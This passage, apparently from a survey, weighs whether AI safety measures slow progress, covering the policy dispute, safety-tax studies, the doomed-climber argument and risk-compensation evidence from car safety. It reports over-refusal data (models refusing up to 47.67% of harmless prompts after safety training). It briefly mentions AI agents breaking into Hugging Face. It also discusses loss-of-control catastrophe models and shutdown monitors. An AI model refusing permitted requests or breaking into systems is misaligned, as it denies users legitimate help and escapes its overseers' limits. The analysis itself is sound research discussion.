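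Safety measures also differ in what they delay. A pause in training doesn't affect a cancer researcher's existing tools, but it postpones any cure that only a stronger model could find. A filter on biology questions, like the one Fable 5 had at launch, affects the researcher immediately. Critics usually raise the harm of delay as an argument against capability restraint, but the argument applies at least as strongly to some safeguards.

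R Street's argument about growth relies on the history of the internet. In the 1990s America let internet companies try things without asking permission, while Europe regulated them from the top down. The two started roughly level, but 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are now American. Regulation may well have contributed to this gap, but Europe also had less venture capital and a market divided by language, so it's unclear from the comparison how much regulation mattered. Sacks worries about losing a similar lead to China. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he told CBS News in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

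### Who can afford to comply

Another objection is that safety rules protect large companies from small ones. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that an audit is a fixed cost. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $10 million. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to police it. Townhall's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major long-distance airline.

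By July 2023, Andreessen was arguing that companies acting in bad faith had taken over sincere calls for regulation, hoping to shape the rules in their own favor (Fortune, 2023). Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, accusing it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The journalist Reed Albergotti disagreed, judging in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it" and that the dispute was a real disagreement about the technology.

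However, a rule can ruin a company's competitors even if the company proposed it sincerely, or prevent a disaster even if the company proposed it out of self-interest. The fixed-cost argument is sound regardless of motive, but lawmakers can reduce those costs by exempting small developers or paying for the audits. A captured regulator also need not slow AI as a whole. It might hold back start-ups while making large companies more willing to invest, as Schumpeter thought some restrictions did.

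### A brake under someone else's foot

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together, with outside evaluators and help from the government. Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to go ahead. He said their companies were already the leaders and needed nobody's permission.

In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) prints at length, Sacks accepts much of the enabling view. He argues that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, and that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face it was good business to "trade some raw power for reliability and predictability." This amounts to saying that customers want brakes even if they make the car slightly slower. But Sacks objects to a regulator deciding how hard to press them. In August, he had called one plan for testing models before release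 a "DMV for AI," after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line, which would "slow us down horribly." Czerniawski similarly thinks that safety engineering can improve as models become more capable, but that Amodei should have to persuade other developers to slow down instead of having governments compel them.

Driving schools offer a counterexample. Many of their cars have a second brake for the instructor. The learner did not choose it and cannot overrule it, yet it makes people more willing to let learners drive in traffic. But the instructor is in the same car and wants to get somewhere too. A regulator who approves a dangerous model will take the blame for the harm, while one who holds back a useful model will rarely hear from the people it would have helped. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious, which is the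 strongest part of Sacks's case. How much a testing queue would slow developers also depends on how many testers there are and whether they can start before training ends.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe is already moving this way. From 9 December 2026 it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability also avoids the fixed-cost problem, because a company whose product does little harm pays little. But courts act after the harm, and no company can pay out more than it has, so a company worth $10 billion has no more financial reason to avoid a $10 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one.

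### The alignment tax

Besides these objections to rules, there is a technical objection that safety training makes the model itself worse. That loss is part of the alignment tax, or safety tax, which also includes the money and time developers give up to make a system safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021.

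For lost performance there is an exact definition. Let *J*(θ₀) be a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks before safety training, and *J*(θ) its average score afterwards. Then the tax is

*T* = max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ))

If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effects of safety training on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They trained each of three such models for five rounds on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The refusals followed a long chain of reasoning in one dataset, SafeChain, and a short stock thought in the other, DirectRefusal. They then tested the models on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful prompts got a harmful answer.

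| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| LIMO32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |
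| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2% |

These losses are large. All three models started from the same ordinary model, which scored 40.4% on GPQA before reasoning training, so DirectRefusal erased all the gains from that training. LIMO32B had the worst trade-off, because after SafeChain training it lost 8 points of accuracy and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. The researchers also gave s1.1-32B two mathematics tests, and its average across those and GPQA fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal.

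Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But they used a crude form of safety training, drilling the models on refusals without mixing in any mathematics or science. The InstructGPT researchers, by contrast, had recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in data from earlier training.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for part of the loss. The first few words of a model's response largely determine whether it refuses. Ordinary training makes the model imitate every word of a long example equally, so most of the training changes how the model writes and reasons rather than whether it refuses. In the paper's alternative, the model writes its own answers, and training moves its word choices towards those of a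 teacher, which is a frozen copy of the model given extra safety instructions. Where the two already agree, training changes hardly anything. This method gave a better balance of safety and reasoning in all five models tested.

In November 2026 Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further and tried to remove the tax altogether. At each training step they calculated two gradients, which are lists of numbers that show how to adjust the model: *g*ₛ for better safety and *g*ᵣ for better reasoning. If the two pointed in conflicting directions, so that their inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ was negative, they replaced the safety gradient with

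*g̃*ₛ = *g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

This subtracts the part of the safety adjustment that would damage reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, if *g*ᵣ is (1, 0) and *g*ₛ is (−1, 2), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The guarantee is only approximate because it ignores effects that grow with step size.

The results are much better than those of 2025. A model with 7 billion parameters improved its average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 65.8 to 94.3 on safety and from 73.4 to 73.8 on the other tests. The averages hide some losses, such as the smaller model's drop from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

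These results count against *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which defined the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows from safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a gain in one requires a loss in the other.

### Refusals, money and time

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which makes it less useful even if its accuracy doesn't drop. Sun and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter model harmless prompts, many of which looked dangerous. The model refused 4.67% of them before safety training and 22.33% afterwards. When the training left out the extra examples that taught it to answer harmless questions, it refused 47.67%. The rate should be much lower for everyday requests, since few of them look dangerous,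 but a nurse who asks about overdoses may be refused often.

Safety training itself can be very cheap. Huang and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia chips. Training a very large model costs far more. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 chips for one with 671 billion parameters. Companies also have to pay for testers, security staff and the computing that runs their filters, and these bills continue after training ends.

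Of the drawbacks of safety measures, Andreessen and Sacks care most about lost time. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a late November 2026 post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A single delay like this makes later models six weeks late but doesn't change the pace after that. If a company that produced a model every 26 weeks added six weeks to each one, it would produce about a fifth fewer models per year.

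### Why a tax does not refute the analogy

Brakes are heavy, and a car would accelerate slightly faster without them, but the weight is worth carrying if stopping distance limits the car's speed. Suppose better brakes reduce a car's top speed from 180 to 178 km/h and raise its safe speed from 78 to 102 km/h. The driver can then safely go 24 km/h faster, despite the lower top speed. On a tractor with a top speed of 40 km/h, the same brakes would add weight without letting it go any faster.

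AI users differ in the same way. A company could hardly release s1.1-32B to the public when it answered 60% of harmful questions. After DirectRefusal training it answered fewer than 1%, but it had lost about half its accuracy, so the company might not want it. A student who uses the model only for mathematics would not ask harmful questions anyway, so either kind of training leaves the student worse off. With Sun and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model, the company gains a lot while the student loses almost nothing.

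Measuring the net effect would require comparing the uses that safety training makes possible with the uses it spoils, which neither Huang's group nor Sun's did. The less capability safety training removes, the more likely it is to help overall. But a rule that requires the same safety measures for every AI system will still burden some systems that don't need them all, and Sacks and R Street can fairly object to that.

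### The red flag laws

Andreessen also argues from history. In *Marc Andreessen*, an episode of the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's podcast Huberman Lab, he said that every new technology sets off a moral panic, and gave bicycles, jazz, electric lighting and cars as examples. Under the red flag laws, a man had to walk ahead of a car waving a red flag to warn people. The car could go no faster than he walked, so this brake made the car pointless. But Andreessen's list includes only fears that now look silly, and leaves out justified ones, such as those many people had about asbestos and leaded petrol.

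In November 2026 the Australian economist John Quiggin replied on the blog Crooked Timber with a fuller history of Britain's laws. Parliament had passed them for steam traction engines, which farmers might drive between farms, and the main worry was that they would scare horses. It dropped the flag requirement in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. It repealed the rest in 1896, when England had a few dozen cars at most, after pressure from a small but powerful lobby of wealthy car owners and manufacturers.

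Britain then set a speed limit of 14 mph and soon raised it to 20 mph. As cars spread among the upper class, drivers largely ignored the limit, and Parliament abolished it in 1931. In 1934, when barely one household in ten owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. The next year Britain introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, enforcing it with unmarked police cars and more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first calendar year. Road deaths fell by more than 10% in that first year. After decades of further measures, including roundabouts, safer cars and better driver training, fewer than 2,000 people a year now die on British roads, and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by about 99%.

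Quiggin's history weakens Andreessen's example but does not refute it. The flag requirement held back hardly any cars, but the remaining restrictions still applied when the first cars arrived, so the example is a fair warning about rules that outlive their purpose. The period after the repeal is a better guide to a world with many cars. Most people killed on the roads in 1934 were not in cars, so drivers did not bear most of the risk they created, and letting each driver choose a speed worked badly. The 20 mph limit had also done little good while drivers could ignore it. The effect of the 30 mph limit is harder to isolate because Britain also began requiring new drivers to pass a driving test in 1935.

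None of this shows whether rules made cars faster. If both of Quiggin's long-run figures start in the mid-1930s, people in Britain now travel more than 20 times as far by road as they did then, so strict rules did not prevent an enormous increase in driving. That is growth in deployment, and cheaper cars and higher incomes could explain most of it. The 30 mph limit in towns was meant to slow drivers down, and it did. Seat belts are closer to what supporters of the brakes analogy have in mind. When the Australian state of Victoria made them compulsory in 1970, deaths fell by 13% in a year, and nobody had to drive more slowly.

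## The argument that safety measures make the eventual failure worse

According to one argument, safety measures are dangerous because they let AI go further. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reason that if a serious failure is coming anyway, a measure that postpones it gives AI more time to grow powerful, and a more powerful AI will do more damage when it fails. They present the argument partly as a puzzle. They find the conclusion hard to believe, and want anyone who rejects it to say which premise is false.

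### The doomed rock climber

Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks someone watching for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it would not prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from much higher would kill her. So it would be wrong to give her the chalk, even though it is safety equipment.

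This version assumes it is certain that she will fall, that a higher fall is worse, and that chalk leads to a higher fall. Cappelen and colleagues then relax the last two assumptions in what they call the non-deterministic version. If there are spikes and pillows on the ground, a high fall onto a pillow may hurt less than a low fall onto a spike, but higher falls can still be worse on average. Applied to AI, the non-deterministic version has four premises.

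1. **Certain Failure.** A safety failure will occur.
2. **Getting Worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. **Common Decency.** If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Let *P* be the power of AI when it first fails and *B* the badness of the world. By Comparison, the expected value of *P* is higher with safety measures than without them. By Getting Worse, whichever option has the higher expected *P* also has the higher expected *B*. So we should expect a worse world with safety measures, and by Common Decency we shouldn't provide them. The argument needs Certain Failure because *P* would be undefined in a future where AI never failed.

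The paper defines "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not count. It acknowledges that the choice of definition is delicate. Certain Failure would be easy to accept if much smaller accidents counted, because AI has already had some. If only human extinction counted, Getting Worse would be hard to accept, because one extinction is about as bad as another. The paper also acknowledges that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until AI can cause that much damage, but it expresses doubt that there is a maximum, since AI could also enslave or torture people. If killing everybody is the maximum, then postponing the failure once AI can do that makes it no worse and gives people extra years of life.

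The argument is easier to defend than it looks, because it doesn't depend on risk compensation. AI is becoming more powerful every year, so if a safety measure postpones the first failure without slowing progress, AI will be more powerful when it fails. If its power doubled every year, a three-year delay would mean that the AI was eight times as powerful when it failed as it would have been without the safeguard, even if no developer had sped up.

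Most everyday safety measures don't make the eventual failure worse. Locking a front door, for example, doesn't produce more powerful burglars. Aviation is closer to the AI case, since maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people. Cappelen and colleagues think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this harm, but they would be more troubled if aircraft were on course to carry millions of people each.

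The argument also doesn't count against capability restraint. Halting the development of stronger AI can postpone a failure without making AI more powerful in the meantime, so Comparison is false for a halt. After the abstract of Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's paper appeared on an online forum, one reader who had skimmed the paper complained that it overlooked pausing or halting, which the reader considered the main safety measure people were arguing for. This is a fair complaint about the broad use of the word "safety," but the paper's reasoning is compatible with a pause. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest that their argument could support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. The argument is directed at alignment and safeguards, and another reader, who had proposed alignment methods, admitted that the criticism applied to them.

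### When a worse failure is worth risking

A third reader asked whether the paper was just assuming its conclusion. Certain Failure does assume a great deal, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that without a particular safety measure, AI has a 0.9 probability of a failure that would do 10 units of damage. The measure cuts the probability to 0.5, but AI is more powerful by the time it fails, so the damage rises to 15 units. Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the damage. It falls from 0.9 × 10 = 9 to 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so the measure is worth having even though it makes the failure worse.

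More generally, let the measure change the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and the damage from *D*₀ to *D*₁. Expected harm rises only if *p*₁*D*₁ is greater than *p*₀*D*₀, which means that

*D*₁/*D*₀ > *p*₀/*p*₁

In the example, *p*₀/*p*₁ is 0.9/0.5, so the measure would do more harm than good only if damage rose to more than 1.8 times its original level, from 10 units to over 18. The table uses the same starting point and varies how well the measure works.

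| Probability of failure with the measure | Expected harm if damage is 15 | Break-even damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 11.25 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 90 |

If failure is certain with or without the measure, both probabilities are 1, and so is their ratio. Any increase in damage then makes the measure harmful. The doomed climber is in this situation. Chalk can't make her less likely to fall, so it has no benefit to offset the harm of falling from higher up.

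Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, applies a similar test to a related argument by Inchul Yum, who worries that aligned AI systems would be easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini replies that we should compare the probability of a safe outcome with and without alignment. Yum lists advanced bioweapons among the possible bad results of aligned AI, but leaves out the catastrophe from misaligned AI that alignment is supposed to prevent. Almost any safety measure would look bad if, as here, we counted only the harms it added.

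Cappelen and colleagues could answer that the hypothetical measure may only have postponed the failure. If it reduces the probability of failure within ten years to 0.5, the failure may still come in the eleventh year. The relevant probability covers the whole period in which AI could fail, and they expect it to be close to 1 if that period is long enough.

### Whether failure is certain

The paper calls people who reject Certain Failure optimists. They have to believe that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters much rarer isn't enough, because rarer disasters also come later, when AI is stronger. If there is no limit to the damage AI can do, optimists have to believe that safety will come arbitrarily close to perfect. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety will improve this much.

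The first is called bottlenecking. Every protection depends at some point on something fallible, such as the programmer who writes a monitor, the regulator who sets a rule or the device that cuts the power, and each of these can realistically be made only so reliable. But several protections together can be more reliable than any one of them. If three independent protections each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together only once in a million. This reply assumes that the protections fail independently, but one clever attack, or one mistaken belief about a model, may defeat several at once.

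Their second reason, the perfection barrier, is that safety requires precise control, whereas a powerful system acting at random will do plenty of damage. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. The argument seems right for a powerful system that is already out of control, but it's less convincing for deliberate attacks, which can also require precision. A terrorist who wants to release a disease has to get many steps right, and a safeguard may need to block only one of them.

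Their third reason, equilibrium fluctuation, is a reply to optimists who hope that AI itself will improve safety as it grows stronger. Even if AI's powers to protect and to harm stayed evenly matched on average, each would sometimes get ahead of the other. They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both getting stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but a single lapse brings disaster, and the disaster is greater if the first lapse comes later.

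Whether these obstacles make failure certain depends on how the risk changes over time. If bottlenecks prevent anyone from getting the risk below 0.1% a year, the probability of at least one failure is about 5% over 50 years, 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000 years. If instead the risk starts at 10% in the first year and halves every year, the probability that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. So optimists need the risk to keep falling quickly, or the period of danger to end, but they don't need perfect safety by any particular date.

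Two 2026 models of AI development take the second route. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and treats it as a hazard that adds up over time. It cites a worked example in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% over a period of very rapid progress at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the same figure and assumes that the danger ends when that period does, for example because a very capable AI still under human control can help align its successors. In this model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%.

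Suppose the year of research came before the whole climb. A 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. Multiplying by 0.36 gives 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or about 39%. That is still a terrible risk, but the damage would have to be about 1.9 times as great to cancel the benefit, and it's hard to see how an irreversible loss of control could become nearly twice as bad. The 0.36 is an assumption, however. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

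Few people who worry about AI treat the worst outcome as certain. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. This weakens the argument for anyone whose main concern is extinction, because it leaves a large probability of survival that safety measures could protect or increase. It doesn't refute Certain Failure, since an event needs to kill only 10,000 people to count as a failure.

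*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), which shares two authors with the paper, describes four ways humanity might survive, including successful alignment. Svarc objected that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had not shown that very powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with people. They replied that they had never claimed to prove that alignment would fail, only that it faced serious difficulties.

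A sceptic might instead refuse to assign probabilities to such events. Cappelen and colleagues mention this reply but leave it for later work. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025), a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, draws the relevant distinction between risk and uncertainty. This scepticism would undermine the break-even calculation, but it would also undermine the climbing argument, because Getting Worse and Comparison are both claims about what we should expect.

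### Making the failure less harmful

We could put a net under the climber instead of preventing her fall. The paper calls this mitigation and says it targets Getting Worse, because a high fall into a net may be better than a low fall onto rock. In AI, mitigation would include limits on how far a malfunctioning system's actions can spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that restricting access, limiting what a system can execute and containing failures may reduce risk while preserving the system's useful abilities. It adds that greater capability may strengthen safeguards, so a more powerful system need not be more dangerous.

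Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release, but they doubt that it would do much against a final catastrophe. Mitigation depends on fallible people too, and undoing harm can be harder than preventing it, or impossible when people have died. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling the ripple would take extraordinarily precise action.

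They also argue that mitigation can backfire by changing when failures happen. If mitigation delays a failure, AI will be stronger when it comes. Even if the average date stays the same, a wider spread of dates can increase the expected damage. For example, suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but expected damage rises to (25 + 225)/2 = 125. This result depends on damage continuing to accelerate. If damage stopped growing in year 10, the wider spread would reduce expected damage to (25 + 100)/2 = 62.5.

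Any added harm from delaying a failure also has to be weighed against the protection that safety measures provide. A measure that prevents 70% of the damage is worth having even if the delay doubles the damage the failure would otherwise do, because the result is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 of the original damage, a 40% reduction.

The paper's most important concession is about handles fixed to the cliff, which make a fall less likely and which the climber can grab to slow herself if she does fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the handles could be a great idea even though she may well get higher with them, because the expected impact is less severe. Many AI safeguards are supposed to work like handles. A monitor that can shut an agent down may prevent it from starting something harmful, and may also interrupt the harm halfway. Supporters of the argument would therefore have to show, for each safeguard,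 that it is more like chalk than like a handle.

### Looking past the first failure

The paper groups its remaining critics as holists, who accept that safety makes the first failure worse but think we should judge the whole sequence of events. The paper says that holists challenge Comparison, but this seems to be a mistake. Comparison is only about how powerful AI is when it first fails, and holists can agree with it. They deny Getting Worse, the claim that a worse first failure means a worse world.

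Some holists think that people will learn from failure, and that a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. But chalk may also change the number of falls. Suppose that over 20 years, AI without safeguards would have ten failures that killed 10,000 people each, while AI with safeguards would have two that killed 30,000 each. The safeguards would make the first failure three times as deadly but reduce total deaths from 100,000 to 60,000. Applying the argument to each failure separately leaves out the eight failures that the safeguards prevent.

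Other holists point to the benefits AI could bring before it fails, such as cures for disease. Cappelen and colleagues call this calculation speculative, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on the benefits, but it also counts against the premise Getting Worse, which is a claim about the whole world, benefits included.

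A third group thinks the worst is coming whatever we do, so we may as well prevent smaller disasters on the way. The paper illustrates this with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but is obviously right because it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000.

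The paper replies that we can't be certain of the later disasters in AI, and that the first might help prevent the next. If losing the village led the town to protect itself, and so cut the probability of the second attack by 7 percentage points, it would save an expected 2,100 people, more than the 2,000 lost in the village. The paper also argues that saving people along the way could bring the final catastrophe sooner, because when AI seems safe, the trust that Kelly hoped for attracts more money, which speeds up development.

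*AI Survival Stories* suggests that early accidents might save lives later, and that preventing them may remove the warnings that would win public support for a ban on more powerful AI. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of an uncertain future benefit. They also doubt that allowing accidents would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a large one might come too late, and a misaligned AI might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. They add that preventing small accidents teaches people how to prevent large ones, with less harm than learning from the accidents themselves.

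Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they had only recommended making good use of accidents that happen anyway, and did not support causing or allowing accidents. That position is much more acceptable, but it gives no reason to withhold safety measures, because a government can prepare to respond to an accident while also trying to prevent it.

### Why chalk is not a brake

The doomed climber can only go up or fall, so chalk only raises the point from which she falls. A driver can also stop, and a stopped car won't run into anything. Brakes therefore make a collision less likely, but chalk can't do the same for a fall that is certain. Brakes also help when the driver uses them too late, and in this respect they are like the handles on the cliff. A driver who reacts slowly at 102 km/h and hits an obstacle at 88 km/h does so with about a quarter less energy than without brakes.

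Whether an AI safety measure is more like chalk or a brake depends on what it can do when something goes wrong. A filter that blocks most dangerous requests but will eventually miss one that matters is like chalk if its main effect is to keep development going until that failure. A shutdown switch is more like a brake if it works on the system in question. Capability restraint can stop development itself, if anyone is able and willing to use it in time.

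But in one respect AI is more like climbing than driving. A car's danger comes from its speed and ends when the car stops, whereas a climber who stops halfway up is still just as far from the ground. A laboratory that halts training still has the models it has built. Halting ends the step hazard of moving to stronger systems, but the state hazard of the existing ones continues until the laboratory makes them safe or takes them out of use, which it can't do for a stolen copy.

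## Whether added safety is spent on more speed

The argument about the doomed climber holds even if safety measures never lead developers to take extra risks. If they do, AI will be even more powerful when it first fails, which strengthens the premise called Comparison. Supporters of the brakes analogy also expect developers to go further, but they consider that the benefit. The danger depends on how much of the added safety developers keep rather than use to go faster.

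Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity feel or be safer. Suppose 100 people a year die on a certain road, and new equipment in cars would reduce that to 80 if everyone drove as before. If drivers speed up and 88 people die, they have given back 8 of the 20 lives that the equipment would have saved, a partial offset of 40%. If 100 people die, the offset is full. If 110 die, it is more than full, and the road is more dangerous than it was without the equipment. In general, if *D*₀ is the number of deaths before the change, *D*₁ the number we would expect if nobody changed their behavior, and *D*₂ the actual number, then

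offset = (*D*₂ − *D*₁)/(*D*₀ − *D*₁)

A full offset can still be useful because drivers arrive sooner at the same risk, which is the benefit described by "brakes let cars go faster". But it doesn't reduce deaths, if that was the goal.

### Peltzman's claim about car safety rules

Risk compensation is often called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In Peltzman's 1975 study of the results, the finding he was most confident of was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (reprinted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

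Peltzman (1975) argued that safety rules give drivers less reason to avoid a crash because they make crashes less harmful to drivers. He concluded that the rules had protected people inside cars, but that additional deaths among people outside them, such as pedestrians and cyclists, had fully cancelled the gain.

Peltzman's evidence was indirect. He worked from trends in published death figures and their relation to economic and other variables, as Robertson (1977) noted in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. National totals cannot show whether the cars that hit pedestrians had the new equipment. The result also depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), an exchange between the two, H. C. Joksch built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to illustrate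 how people can misuse such trends.

*Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. It estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. The regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

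Economists who reexamined the question also found less compensation than Peltzman had. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or none. A partial offset is therefore plausible for the rules of the 1960s, but the evidence for a full one is weak.

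### Anti-lock brakes

Most of those rules made crashes less harmful. Anti-lock brakes fit the analogy better because they are meant to prevent crashes. They release and reapply the brakes many times a second so that the wheels don't lock and the driver can keep steering.

In Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested risk homeostasis theory, which predicts that drivers will change their behavior until they return to the level of risk they accept. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. This is a strong design because people who choose to buy a safety feature may be unusually careful anyway. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they identified six ways drivers compensated. For example, some paid less attention because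 they felt safer, and some overestimated how much the brakes would protect them in certain conditions. These mechanisms explain how drivers can lose the benefit of better brakes, but not how much of it they lose. Taxi drivers elsewhere seem to have compensated too. In a 1996 study cited by de Winter (2016), Sagberg and colleagues found that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed other vehicles more closely than taxis without them.

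Ordinary drivers may behave differently. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes an earlier experiment with 80 drivers on a closed track. Drivers who heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and then practiced emergency stops with them drove faster, but those who only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster. Few people get such training outside experiments. In a national telephone survey, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had anti-lock brakes.

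Mazzae and colleagues then measured the speed of passing cars from bridges over four Ohio highways, and used license plates to identify which ones had anti-lock brakes. Cars with them were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that drivers were not compensating in everyday driving. That conclusion goes a little far, because they measured only speed, on divided highways in daylight, and drivers might still have taken bends faster or left smaller gaps.

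The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, later examined actual crashes. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, used data from 1995 to 2007. They calculated the ratio of crashes that anti-lock brakes might affect to crashes that they probably wouldn't, such as those in which another vehicle hit a stationary car. They then compared this ratio between cars of the same make and model with and without anti-lock brakes. The table gives their results for passenger cars.

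| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% | −4% to +2% |
| Fatal, car ran off the road | +9% | +3% to +15% |
| Fatal, car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | −20% to −5% |
| Fatal, driver at fault hit another vehicle on a wet, snowy or icy road | −12% | −20% to −3% |
| All crashes, including nonfatal ones | −6% | −8% to −4% |

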